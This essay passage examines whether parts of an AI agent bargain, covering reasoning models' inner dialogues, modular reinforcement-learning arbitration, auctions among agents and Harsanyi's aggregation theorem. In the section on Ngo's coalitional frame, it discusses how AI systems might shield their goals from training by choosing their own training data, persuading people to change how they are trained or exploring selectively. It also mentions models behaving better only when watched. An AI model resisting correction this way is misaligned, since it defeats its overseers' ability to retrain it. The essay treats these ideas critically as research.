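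In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that such reasoning often resembles a conversation. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, math, science and other areas to two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary chat models. They then used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count four conversational behaviors in the answers: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciling them.

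After adjusting for length, the share of answers with question-and-answer exchanges was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for its chat counterpart. The share was 21 points higher for shifts in perspective and 19 points higher for reconciliation. QwQ-32B differed even more from its own counterpart, with a gap of 29 points for conflict. In one chemistry problem, the judging model identified five perspectives in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, among them a skeptical checker and an expert who recalled similar reactions.

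Kim and colleagues tested whether the judge could count voices by giving it 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimate of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true number (0.86), and in debates with two speakers it attributed 82% of the words correctly. All the debates had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show how often the judge would mistake one person who often changes their mind for several speakers.

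The researchers also took a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and strengthened a feature that responds to expressions of surprise in conversations, such as "Oh!", while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. Each puzzle involves combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four conversational behaviors became more common. Pushing the feature the other way reduced accuracy to 23.8%.

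This is strong evidence that the feature matters for these puzzles, but weaker evidence that a society solves them, because strengthening the feature also made the model check its results and abandon failed attempts more often. "Oh!" may simply be what a model tends to write before it checks something.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same kind of puzzle with

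reward = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × correct format.

This formula does not favor conversation. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and questions and conflict became more frequent. By step 120, the judge found two personas that called themselves "we", one methodical and the other more exploratory. Reconciliation hardly increased, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that the approaches compete rather than work together effectively.

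Training on written dialogues first also helped. At step 40, a model that had started with dialogues reached about 38% accuracy, compared with 28% for one that had started with monologues about the same problems. In a second small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the accuracies at step 150 were 40% and 18%.

The voices meet two of the conditions for bargaining fairly easily, since they can refer to each other and respond to what the other has written. But they probably have nothing to bargain over. The reward depends on the whole answer, so reinforcement doesn't favor the voice whose suggestion is adopted. Both voices also count 32 as success. If one proposes starting with a multiplication and the other objects, they disagree about what will work, and they can settle that by trying it, without either giving anything up.

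A model could write a dialogue between characters with opposing interests, such as one who wants to release a program today and one who wants to test it for another week. But they might have no more at stake than characters in a novel, whose author can let either one win without losing anything. The claim that the voices are parties to a bargain would be easier to defend if training rewarded them separately, so that one could gain influence by reducing the other's, and if their goals continued to affect the model's choices after the dialogue ended. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the reasoning is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind's simulation of such a discussion.

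Writing a deal down also only partly secures it. If one voice agrees to try the other's method first in return for having its own tried later, the agreement stays in the text, where both can refer to it. But they will keep it only if the model has learned to continue such texts with promises being kept.

### Training and Ngo's coalitional frame

Training is the slowest of the three timescales, and a lasting deal would matter most there. One value might accept less influence now in exchange for surviving later changes to the network. The circuits that competed in the grokking experiments could not make such a trade. To bargain over training, values would need some influence over how it changes the network.

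AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how this might work in *Coalitional agency*. He starts from the premise that an intelligent agent has reasons both to preserve its goals and to revise them. For example, a medieval believer might above all want their soul to go to heaven. If they later conclude that souls and heaven don't exist, keeping this goal would mean basing every decision on elaborate hypotheticals in which souls and heaven are real. It would be more sensible to drop the goal or replace it with something close, such as avoiding torture while alive. Ngo calls the pull toward simpler, more unified goals systematization and proposes that agents balance it against their existing goals through bargaining. He calls his three assumptions about this process the coalitional frame.

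Ngo assumes that goals are subagents that understand their situation, pursue their own interests and have something like a sense of self-preservation. He acknowledges that this is speculative, since people still debate whether AI systems as a whole have such awareness. He defends the assumption by saying that inner conflict in humans is hard to describe without it. He finds it plausible for high-level subagents, such as those that correspond to broad worldviews, and less plausible the lower the level.

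The appeal to human experience is fairly weak evidence, because people also describe their cars and computers as stubborn. One part can anticipate another that doesn't understand what is happening, as the shopper who avoids the sweets aisle illustrates. Simple agents don't need subagents either. A chess program can play very effectively to win with a search procedure and one fixed rule for scoring positions. Ngo could accept all this and still be right about more complex agents, but the assumption would then need evidence from those agents.

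**Bargaining shapes how goals change.** Here the parties are the existing goals and a higher-level goal of systematizing them. Ngo himself raises the objection that gradient descent will update a network without its consent. He replies that AI systems could eventually influence their own updates. They might select or create their training data, or persuade people to change how they are trained. They might also explore selectively, so that training never reinforces certain behavior, or choose what to think about while training assigns credit.

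All of these could work in principle, and Zhao and colleagues' experiments with answer formats show that what a model tends to do affects what training reinforces. But that effect requires no plan, and even a deliberate effect would not have to involve a bargain, because an agent with a single goal would have just as much reason to protect it from training. Supporting Ngo's assumption would require evidence that a goal changed in a way that reflected concessions between several goals.

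**Goals can make agreements that bind.** Ngo assumes that outside incentives don't dominate an agent's behavior but do affect its goals' bargaining positions and how easily those goals can commit themselves. He then asks what would make an agreement binding when nobody enforces it. A later, smarter version of the agent may find an old commitment burdensome and see that it rested on a mistake. The earlier version typically couldn't have predicted whether the later one would keep the commitment. Ngo therefore doubts that the parties could rely on the kind of decision theory in which agents cooperate because each can predict the other's reasoning.

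Ngo suggests an argument from symmetry. If I break my past self's commitments, why should my future self keep mine? An agent that trusts itself over time can achieve more, which might lead many agents to settle on keeping their word. Ngo doesn't claim to have shown that this works, and he treats finding out as a central aim of his research.

The argument gives an agent a reason to be known for keeping promises, but its past selves can't punish it for breaking one. An agent could also decide to keep every commitment except those based on serious errors, and that exception would cover the cases Ngo worries about. If training continues, later updates might also strengthen a goal that wasn't part of the agreement.

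Ngo describes the frame as speculative and vague, and says he would like to formalize it enough to make predictions. It already suggests that if early goals can secure lasting influence, an agent's final goals should depend heavily on which ones it happened to acquire first, and crude early goals should keep some influence even after more sophisticated ones develop. However, this prediction alone would not confirm the frame, because the early lead of some layers in Shen and colleagues' experiments also had lasting effects, without any agreement.

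### A bargain or a learned function

A skeptic can accept everything a network does and still deny that its parts bargain. Each forward pass computes a function of its input, and if the output looks like a compromise, training selected a function that produces compromises. On this view, calling the process bargaining only redescribes the function. Simply adding two parts' scores for each plan can produce an apparent compromise, since the plan with the highest total may be neither part's first choice.

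If the objection rests only on the fact that a network computes a function, it would also rule out the housemates' bargaining over the car, since their brains can be described the same way. A better objection is that a description in terms of bargaining has to predict something that a simpler one doesn't.

Changing the disagreement point, the outcome if no agreement is reached, can test whether an agent's values bargain or are simply added up. Suppose one value favors cheese, another favors a corner of the maze, and the agent has ten minutes to divide between them. If it fails to choose a plan within the first minute, a gate closes and leaves only the cheese within reach. In a second version, the gate leaves only the corner within reach. As long as the agent always chooses in time, both versions offer the same plans with the same results. If the agent simply adds up how much each value favors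 each plan, it should divide its time the same way in both. If the values bargain, cheese should get more time in the first version than in the second, even though the gate never closes.

A positive result would not be conclusive, because the agent might have learned during training that a gate favoring cheese usually means good cheese is nearby. Researchers would therefore have to use defaults unlike any in its training. They could also try an intervention like the swap of "spider" for "ant", changing only what the cheese-related part represents about the outcome without a deal. If the parts are bargaining, this should make that part hold out for more, and blocking its information about the other part should weaken the effect. If the agent divides its time over several rounds and one side breaks a deal, the other should concede less in the next round, even when both could gain by carrying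 on as before.

Ngo gives an example with the same structure, in which a subagent that shares human interests might gain influence because it could easily warn people about the others, even if it never does. Researchers could test this by giving a model a way to report problems and checking whether its behavior improves even if it never reports any. But a model with a single goal might also behave better because it expects someone to be watching. Only evidence from inside the model could show whether one part gained influence because another took its possible warning into account.

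If a network passed these tests in situations far from its training, the skeptic could still say that it computes a learned function, but that function would include representing the other side, responding to its alternatives, and keeping or breaking agreements. If the pattern disappeared in unfamiliar situations, a learned habit that resembles bargaining would be the better explanation.

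## Arbitration: reinforcement learners built from several value modules

Researchers had to search trained networks for the parts described so far. In modular reinforcement learning, designers instead give each of several values its own module and reward from the start, and they choose the rule that arbitrates between the modules. This makes it much easier to see how the rule itself affects an agent's behavior.

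Take a robot with one module for food, one for water and one for warmth. Each module learns a Q-value for every action, which is the total reward it predicts if the robot takes that action now. A discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 when it comes one step later and as 0.81 when it comes two steps later. After each step, the module moves the Q-value of the action just taken toward

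reward + γ × Q-value of the next action.

The robot has only one body, so all the modules learn from the same movements, but each learns from its own reward.

### Highest bid, largest loss or greatest sum

Say the robot can turn left, turn right or go ahead, and the modules have learned these Q-values.

| Module | Left | Right | Ahead | Most it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 10 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
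| Water | 1 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Warmth | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Sum | 14 | 18 | 19 | |

The simplest rule picks the action with the highest single Q-value, so the robot turns left. The water module's Q-value for turning left is 6 lower than for its best action, while the food module gains only 1.

*W-learning* (Humphrys, 1995) proposed a rule based on these losses. Each module has a weight for each situation, and the module with the highest weight chooses the action. Each other module's weight then moves toward its loss, which is the value expected from its own best action minus the value it received. If the food module starts in charge, the robot turns left and the water module's weight rises toward 6. Once the water module takes over, the robot turns right. The food module then loses 1 and the warmth module loses 3, so neither takes over.

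Humphrys describes this as a fair way to resolve competition, because the module that would lose most by being ignored is likely to win. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, compared eight arbitration methods and pointed out that Q-values also show which actions a module can compromise on. A single-goal agent doesn't need that information once it has picked its best action.

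If the robot adds up the Q-values, it goes ahead, because that action has the highest total, although only the warmth module ranks it first. The same three modules can therefore make the robot turn left, turn right or go ahead, depending on the rule, and someone who saw only its movements could easily mistake a change of rule for a change of values.

None of these rules involves bargaining in the strict sense. W-learning comes closest, since a module's weight depends on how much it loses from the other modules' choices. But the module doesn't need to represent the other modules, and it cannot make its behavior conditional on theirs.

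### Modules that expect to be in control

Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars analyzed adding Q-values to maximize total reward in 2003, under the name Q-decomposition. They found that whether it works depends on which "next action" the modules use when they learn. In Q-learning, a module uses the next action that would be best for its own reward. In Sarsa, a closely related method, it uses the action that the whole agent actually takes next. Adding the values can lead to the best overall policy with Sarsa, but generally doesn't with Q-learning.

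Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple example of the failure. An agent stands next to a wall, with a piece of fruit one step away in each of the other three directions. Each piece is worth 1 to its own module, and the agent can't move diagonally. If the modules use Q-learning and γ is 0.9, the totals are

waiting: 3 × 0.9 = 2.7

moving to one piece of fruit: 1 + 2 × 0.81 = 2.62.

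Waiting delays each piece by one step, and every module's Q-value is calculated as if the agent will go straight to that module's fruit afterwards. Moving collects one piece immediately, but the agent must then come back before reaching either of the others, so each of those counts as 0.81. Waiting therefore scores higher. Nothing has changed at the next step, so the agent waits again, and it keeps waiting forever without collecting anything. Each module's prediction would be correct if that module controlled the agent, but the three can't all control it at once.

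The problem disappears if the modules instead learn the value of what the agent will actually do. Collecting the pieces one after another is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 = 2.47, and waiting one step first reduces this to 2.22, so the agent moves.

The agent can get stuck this way even when its options aren't equally good, unlike Buridan's ass, which starves because it can't choose between two equally good options. If two goals are worth 3 and 1, and reaching either ends the trial, waiting scores 0.9 × (3 + 1) = 3.6 and going for the better goal scores 3, so the agent waits. Laroche and colleagues point out that making the agent's choices partly random wouldn't help.

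In an earlier version of the paper, Laroche and colleagues proved that if every module receives all the relevant information about the situation, the modules' Sarsa updates add up exactly to the Q-learning update of a single agent with the summed reward. The modules together learn the same behavior as that single agent, so behavior alone could not reveal that the agent contains several values. In practice, designers usually give each module only the information that concerns it, because that makes its task easier. A module with information only about its own fruit can only estimate where the agent will go next, so the equivalence is no longer guaranteed.

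Making the agent more short-sighted, by lowering γ, can also prevent these traps. In the example with three pieces of fruit, the agent waits only if γ is between 0.5 and 1. Laroche and colleagues prove more generally that such traps can't occur in a predictable environment if the agent can undo every move, no reward is negative and γ is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. With four actions, the limit is 1/3.

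They tested these options in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man. The player collects fruit in a small maze for 1 point each and loses 10 points when one of two randomly moving ghosts touches it. Each of the 75 places where fruit could appear had its own module. When each module estimated values as if it were in control and γ was 0.9, Pac-Boy went straight to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost came close. With γ at 0.4, the same design played almost perfectly.

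With a discount factor γ of 0.9, modules that predicted the agent's actual next action also came close to the best possible play, even though each saw only a small part of the situation. When the researchers added random noise to the rewards, these modules did better than the short-sighted ones, even if their own noise had 100 times the variance. A low γ shrinks the value of distant fruit so much that noise easily hides it.

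Modules can also learn as if all future actions will be random. That prevents the agent from getting stuck, but it makes the agent too cautious near danger. For instance, it would avoid crossing a bridge because it would probably fall off if it moved randomly. In Pac-Boy, this version rarely ate all the fruit.

### Values in different units

Another weakness of the robot's Q-values is that the scale of one module's rewards can change which action wins. If the designer multiplies the food module's rewards by 10, its Q-values become 100, 90 and 90. The module would act as before on its own, but left now wins under all three rules, with the highest bid (100), the largest possible loss (10) and the greatest sum (104).

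This is harmless when the modules' rewards are shares of one overall score, because the score is a common unit. When the modules have different goals, there may be no correct answer to how much warmth one unit of food is worth. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents that add their modules' values perform worse when the reward scales are incomparable, so designers can't freely combine modules written by different people. The paper's solution is to train the arbitrator as well, using Q-learning. This helps in practice, but the arbitrator then needs its own reward, and whoever defines that reward decides how much each module's goal matters.

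Rescaling every module's values to run from 0 to 1 in each situation also removes the units. But then a choice between two almost equally good meals counts as much as a choice between eating and starving. Using only the modules' rankings avoids units, but is subject to the limits Arrow's theorem places on voting.

Problems of scale can appear even in a game with a score. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes a Ms. Pac-Man player with a module for every pellet, piece of fruit and ghost. The modules drew on almost 1,800 small value functions, each of which learned how readily random movement leads to one place on the map. The system multiplied each function's value by the reward assigned to whatever was at that place, such as 10 for a pellet or −1,000 for a dangerous ghost, and added the results.

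Its scores rose to about 10,000 points and then started to fall. The player had trouble finishing levels because, when only a few pellets remained, the values for avoiding ghosts outweighed the rest. Suppose moving toward the last pellet has a pellet value of 6 and a ghost value of −20, while moving away has values of 5.5 and −18. The totals are −14 and −12.5, so the player moves away from the pellet, even though the ghosts may be far away. The researchers solved this by rescaling the values for scoring points to between 0 and 1 and reducing the ghost multiplier to −10. In the example, dividing both pellet values by the larger one gives 1 and 0.92, and the smaller multiplier shrinks the ghost values to −0.20 and −0.18. The totals become 0.80 and 0.74, so the player moves toward the pellet.

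The game's rules set how many points a pellet is worth but not how many a life is worth. Van Seijen and colleagues had to choose that number, and the best choice changed with the rest of the system. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues a related line of research that uses separate learners for reward and punishment. Combining those learners raises the same issue.

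### What separate values add to learning

With the rescaling, the Ms. Pac-Man system averaged 25,304 points from the usual start and 23,770 from random starting positions. The human scores used for comparison were 15,693 and 15,375, and the best earlier learning systems had reached 6,673 and 2,251. In a separate experiment, the system got the maximum of 999,990 points by recording action sequences that had completed a level and replaying them. That worked because the game unfolds the same way each time, so this score provides little evidence about modules.

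The main result doesn't isolate the benefit of separate values either, because the researchers also supplied a good deal of knowledge about the game, including where each object was. When they gave the object positions to A3C, a standard learner with a single reward, its score rose only from 2,168 to 2,423 points, which suggests that the positions alone weren't decisive. But they didn't give A3C the ready-made division of the task into places to reach. A simpler experiment, in which agents collected five pieces of fruit on a grid, is better evidence. Van Seijen and colleagues trained the same network on either one combined value or ten separate ones, and it performed clearly better with the separate values.

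Laroche and colleagues' results suggest why. They calculated the correct values for a similar task and trained networks to reproduce them from 1,000 examples. Agents that added up separate values did better than agents that used a single value for the whole task, because the separate values were much easier to learn. In theory, an agent that follows the true value of the whole task should do better, since adding up separate values ignores how collecting one piece of fruit affects the route to the next. The advantage of separate values shrank greatly as γ approached 1 and agents began to get stuck.

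In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) studied agents that had to keep several internal levels steady, as an animal does with water and sugar. The agents moved around a grid with four resources concentrated in different places. Each agent had four internal levels, which started at 0.5, below their ideal of 5. Each level fell slightly at every step and rose when the agent stood where the matching resource was plentiful. One agent had a single network, rewarded for getting closer to all four ideals together. The other had four networks, each rewarded for one level, and took the action with the highest Q-value summed across the networks. Each agent had about 1.09 million adjustable weights in total.

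The single network needed a period of random movement at the start of training, and did better the longer that period was. The modular agent needed almost no random movement to do at least as well as the best single networks. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that exploration comes from the modules themselves, because following one gives the others new experience. When the agent goes to the water because its water level is lowest, the sugar module learns about places it would never have led the agent to.

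Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one level at 20, far above anything the agent had experienced. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, while the single network's control of them was disturbed and didn't clearly recover. Some of this difference may come from the formula for the combined reward rather than from having one network. The single agent's reward was the reduction in

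drive = √(sum of the four distances from the ideals, each to the fourth power).

If three levels are each 1 away from their ideals and the fourth is at its ideal, correcting one of the three lowers the drive from 1.73 to 1.41, a reward of 0.32. If the fourth level is stuck at 20, its distance of 15 dominates the sum, and the same correction earns only about 0.002. The module for the corrected level would still receive its full reward of 1. A single network trained on the plain sum of the four modules' rewards would be a fairer comparison.

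Both agents also used a γ of 0.5, which the researchers chose because it suited the single network. At that value, waiting and moving score the same in the example with three pieces of fruit. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well modules that score actions as if they were in control would handle needs that require longer planning.

The group's larger study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found similar benefits in various environments. Modular agents also coped better as the number of needs grew. The study suggests this could help explain why people have long described humans as having "multiple selves". *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes its modules as subagents that compete when the agent selects an action, but in the 2022 version the agent only added up the modules' Q-values.

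These benefits for learning don't show that an agent with several needs must have several rewards. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites the group's results in favor of keeping objectives separate but accepts that a fixed formula can combine several drives into one reward. Even weights that change with the context can be included in the agent's description of its situation. The paper finds a greater difficulty in drives that are constraints to satisfy rather than quantities to maximize, such as keeping body temperature within a safe range.

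More recent work has also let the arbitration rule develop during training. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) compared a single recurrent network with a controller whose specialized modules share control according to learned weights that sum to one. The modular controller earned more reward on average, although the comparisons used only three and six training runs. By the end of training, it gave most of the control to only a few modules at a time. But it didn't necessarily switch to the right module when circumstances changed, and the paper suggests rewarding different modules for taking over in different conditions.

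### Paying for the right to act

Under the three rules for the robot, a module could gain influence by inflating its Q-values. Ordinary training doesn't encourage this, because it pushes each Q-value toward the reward that follows. Training would encourage it if it rewarded a module whenever the robot took the action that module rated highest. Auctions counter this incentive by charging modules for their bids.

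In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose winning is worth 7 to a bidder. If the best rival bid is 5, the bidder pays 5 whether it bids 7 or 20. If the best rival bid is 9, a bid of 20 wins, but the bidder pays 9 and is worse off by 2. Exaggerating therefore never helps, which makes the auction incentive-compatible, at least for a single sale between bidders who don't collude.

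Chang et al. (2020) used auctions of this kind to study how a society of simple agents can function as one "super-agent". They compare it to a corporation, which may seem to maximize profit like a single person but consists of people solving their own problems. The agents buy and sell the right to act, so an agent can profit by creating a situation in which the next agent will pay a lot for that right. In *Decentralized reinforcement learning*, Chang and Kaushik (2020) contrast modular systems with ordinary neural networks, in which all parameters are coupled.

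In Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer's theory of bounded rational inductive agents, hypotheses compete in auctions to make the agent's decisions. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a certain reward. Among the hypotheses that can afford to pay what they promise, the one that promises the most makes the decision, pays that amount and receives whatever reward the agent gets. If it promises 8 and the agent gets 5, it loses 3, so a hypothesis that regularly promises too much runs out of money. The hypotheses make conflicting predictions about how to get reward, but their values don't conflict, since the same reward counts for all of them.

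*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to language models. Its agents all use the same model with fixed weights and differ only in their instructions. At each step, the agents whose instructions fit the situation enter an auction, and the highest bidder acts. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward from the task.

Suppose a planner, a solver and a checker win in turn with bids of 2, 5 and 8, and the task then pays 10. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 5 from the solver, a profit of 3. The solver pays 5 and receives 8, also a profit of 3. The checker pays 8 and receives 10, a profit of 2. All three profit, although the task pays only the checker. Each agent also pays rent between tasks. The system replaces bankrupt agents with altered versions and makes modified copies of rich ones.

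On a set of math problems, a population based on Llama 3.1 8B improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run, but it averaged 43.9% across runs, below the 51.9% officially reported for the same model working alone. On financial research tasks, the full system averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single agent with all the tools.

| Financial research tasks | Average | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
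| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No copying of rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No replacement of bankrupt agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

On average, the auction added only 4.5 percentage points, while replacing failed agents added 26.5, so most of the improvement seems to come from selection between tasks rather than from bidding within them. The agents also can't bid strategically, because the system permanently fixes each newcomer's bid. It sets the bid just above the highest competitor's, which guarantees that the newcomer will win once and be tested.

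## Weighted sums of utilities

Designers of modular agents can choose from several arbitration rules. If the modules have utility functions, a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives a strong reason to add those functions together. Harsanyi was writing about people in a society, but the mathematics applies equally well to the values within an agent.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has three premises, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, set out with very little mathematics. Each party must rank uncertain prospects as an expected utility maximizer would, and so must the merged agent. The third premise is ex-ante Pareto: if one prospect is at least as good as another for every party, the merged agent ranks it at least as high, and if it is also better for some party, the merged agent ranks it higher. Everyone also has to use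 the same probabilities. It follows that

merged utility = Σ weight of party *i* × utility of party *i*, summed over all parties,

with every weight above zero.

To see why, suppose one of an agent's values favors finishing a report and another favors a good night's sleep. Each assigns a utility of 1 to its own goal and 0 to everything else. Compare two coin tosses.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
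| Toss A | Report and sleep | Neither |
| Toss B | Report only | Sleep only |

Both tosses give each value a 50% chance of what it favors. Each value is therefore indifferent between them, and by ex-ante Pareto the merged agent must be too. For an expected utility maximizer, this means that

utility of both + utility of neither = utility of report only + utility of sleep only.

If "neither" counts as zero, getting both is worth exactly the sum of getting each alone. The same argument works for partial successes, such as half a report. And when only the report is at stake, the merged agent has to rank every gamble as the report value does, so its utility for the report can differ from that value's only by a constant factor, which is the weight. (Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, but several later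 proofs avoid it.)

The theorem rules out some concerns for fairness. A merged agent that wanted its values to do equally well would prefer toss A, because toss B always leaves one of them with nothing. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* defends this result by arguing that an extra term for equality can lead to choices that every party rejects. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to give an AI the goals people would have on reflection.) Suppose, for example, that work and rest can each have 4 hours of a 10-hour day, with 2 hours lost to switching, or can toss a coin for all 10. If utility is the number of hours, the toss has an expected value of 5 for each, so both prefer it. An agent that maximized the smaller of the two results would still split the day, because the toss leaves either work or rest with no hours.

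The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to one of the axioms of expected utility theory. The Independence axiom holds that mixing each of two prospects with the same chance of a third never changes which of the two is better. Diamond thought that if only one of two people can have something, tossing a coin for it may be better than giving it to one of them outright, even when the two results are equally good. An expected utility maximizer can't strictly prefer the toss, because the toss's expected utility is the average of two equal numbers.

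A real agent would probably violate the premises now and then, but small violations of ex-ante Pareto still leave its utility function close to a weighted sum. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if the merged agent prefers A to B by at most ε whenever every party finds B at least as good as A, its utility function is within ε/2 of some weighted sum. If ε is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the two differ by at most 0.05 for any outcome.

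### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's theorem shows that weights exist but does not determine their values. A merged agent could give work a weight of 0.99 or 0.01 and satisfy the premises either way.

The weights are also meaningful only if the values' utilities share a common scale. If the rest value's utilities become ten times larger and its weight ten times smaller, the merged agent makes the same choices. The modular agents had the same problem when one module's rewards came in larger units. Observing each value's choices separately can't establish a common scale, because rescaling a value's utilities doesn't change those choices.

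Peitler and Schlag add further axioms that fix the weights. One of them requires the merged ranking to stay the same if two parties swap preferences. They obtain two rules, which both scale each party's utilities so that its worst option is 0 and its best is 1, then add them with equal weights. One rule takes the worst and best from the options currently available, and the other takes them from everything possible in that setting. The two rules can give different results, as in this example.

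| | Work value | Rest value | Scaled sum, without the day off | Scaled sum, with the day off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full day of work | 10 | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Half day of work | 9 | 6 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 |
| Day off | 0 | 10 | | 0 + 1 = 1 |

When only the full and half days are available, scaling over the available options produces a tie, as it always does when two values disagree about two options. Including the day off in the scale shows that choosing a half day over a full day lowers the work value's utility only a little and raises the rest value's utility a lot. The rule that scales over everything possible reflects this difference even when a day off isn't available.

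Peitler and Schlag also apply their approach to one person whose present and future selves disagree about when to consume. If no self cares about what came before it, their rule recommends consuming more later, because earlier selves also value later consumption but later selves gain nothing from past consumption. They leave open whether it is plausible that selves don't care about the past.

The philosopher and economist Amartya Sen questioned whether the sum is really utilitarian, because the utilities in it describe how each party chooses between gambles, which may not measure how well off the party is. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) reply in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* that if one starts with a ranking of riskless options by total utility, anyone who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must use a weighted version of that total. The dispute matters for judging whether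 a merged agent treats its parts fairly, but much less for predicting what it will do.

### Ngo's cakes

Richard Ngo, who proposed the coalitional frame, argued in 2025 that weighted sums are too inflexible for merging agents. In his example, Alice and Bob each have utility equal to the amount of cake they get, and they want to merge into one agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. Whoever has the higher weight gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent is indifferent between all divisions, so the slightest incentive could make it give everything to one of them. They could toss a coin to decide whose weight is higher, but the loser would have good reason to break the deal.

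One commenter on Ngo's post replied that this overstates the danger of extreme outcomes when utilities are linear. If Alice's utility is linear, she will give up a guaranteed amount of cake for slightly more than twice as much in half of all cases and none in the rest. Suppose an hour of work achieves 1.5 times as much as usual on half of all days, and an hour of rest does so on the other half. An even split of the time gives each value 7.5 on its good days and 5 on the others, an average of 6.25. Maximizing the equally weighted sum gives each value 15 on its good days and nothing on the others, a higher average of 7.5.

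Another commenter made a more general argument. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one party better off without making another worse off. If two parties merge into an agent whose policy isn't Pareto-optimal, at least one of them could do better at no loss to the other. Every Pareto-optimal policy, in turn, maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives a short proof of this for agents that can choose between policies at random. Each policy is a point on a graph, with one party's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. Because the agent can randomize between any two policies, the set of points includes the line segment between any two of them, which makes it convex. Through any Pareto-optimal point, there is therefore a straight line that touches the set without cutting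 into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights. Conversely, a policy that maximizes a weighted sum is guaranteed to be Pareto-optimal if both weights are above zero.

Whether the result is an extreme or a compromise depends on the shape of the utilities. Suppose an agent divides 10 hours between work and rest. With linear utilities and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, each hour moved from rest to work adds 0.2 to the total, so work gets all 10. With square-root utilities, the agent maximizes

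0.6 × √(hours of work) + 0.4 × √(hours of rest).

Each further hour of work or rest now adds less to the weighted sum than the one before. The best division gives work (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 times as many hours as rest, because at that point another moment of either adds the same amount.

| Weights for work and rest | Linear utilities | Square-root utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 10 and 0 hours | 6.9 and 3.1 hours |
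| 0.51 and 0.49 | 10 and 0 hours | 5.2 and 4.8 hours |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 0 and 10 hours | 4.8 and 5.2 hours |

With linear utilities, a tiny change in the weights reverses the whole division, while with square-root utilities it shifts less than half an hour. Square-root utilities also imply risk aversion. Under them, 2.5 hours for certain is worth as much as an even chance of all 10 hours or none, whereas with linear utilities the equivalent is 5 hours. Most realistic goals probably have diminishing returns, so Ngo's cakes are a rather special case.

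The Pareto argument still has a gap. With linear utilities, every split maximizes the equally weighted sum, so something other than the sum has to select the even one. The discussion under *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* had raised the same problem years earlier. One party wants 90% of the universe turned into paperclips and the other wants 90% turned into staples, and each has a 30% chance of winning if they fight. A coin toss raises both chances to 50%, but no expected utility maximizer strictly prefers the toss to both of its results. The parties could toss the coin first and then build an agent with the winner's goal. A commenter objected that the coin would then be settling the conflict, and the agent would not embody the parties' joint preferences.

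Critch acknowledges that Pareto optimality is not enough for an agreement. A policy that serves only one party can be Pareto-optimal, and the weights don't reflect what each party would get without a deal, which Nash's bargaining formula uses as its starting point. He suggests changing the utilities very slightly, so that the set of possible results has a curved edge and the weights select a single point.

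### Trust and truthful reports

Ngo agreed with the points about idealized mergers but replied that they no longer hold when the parties can't fully trust each other. Building a weighted sum requires knowing each party's utilities, and in general the only way to learn them is to ask. Suppose the value for rest, which has weight 0.4, reports utilities twice as large as they are. The merged agent then maximizes 0.6 × √(work) + 0.8 × √(rest), and rest gets 6.4 hours instead of 3.1.

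Scaling every report from 0 to 1 prevents this exaggeration but not others. With equal weights and truthful square-root utilities, work and rest get 5 hours each. But the value that favors rest could report a utility of 1 for 9 hours or more and 0 for anything less. Giving all 10 hours to work would score 1, while 1 hour of work and 9 of rest would score 0.32 + 1 = 1.32, so rest would get 9 hours. A weighted sum of reported utilities is therefore not incentive-compatible.

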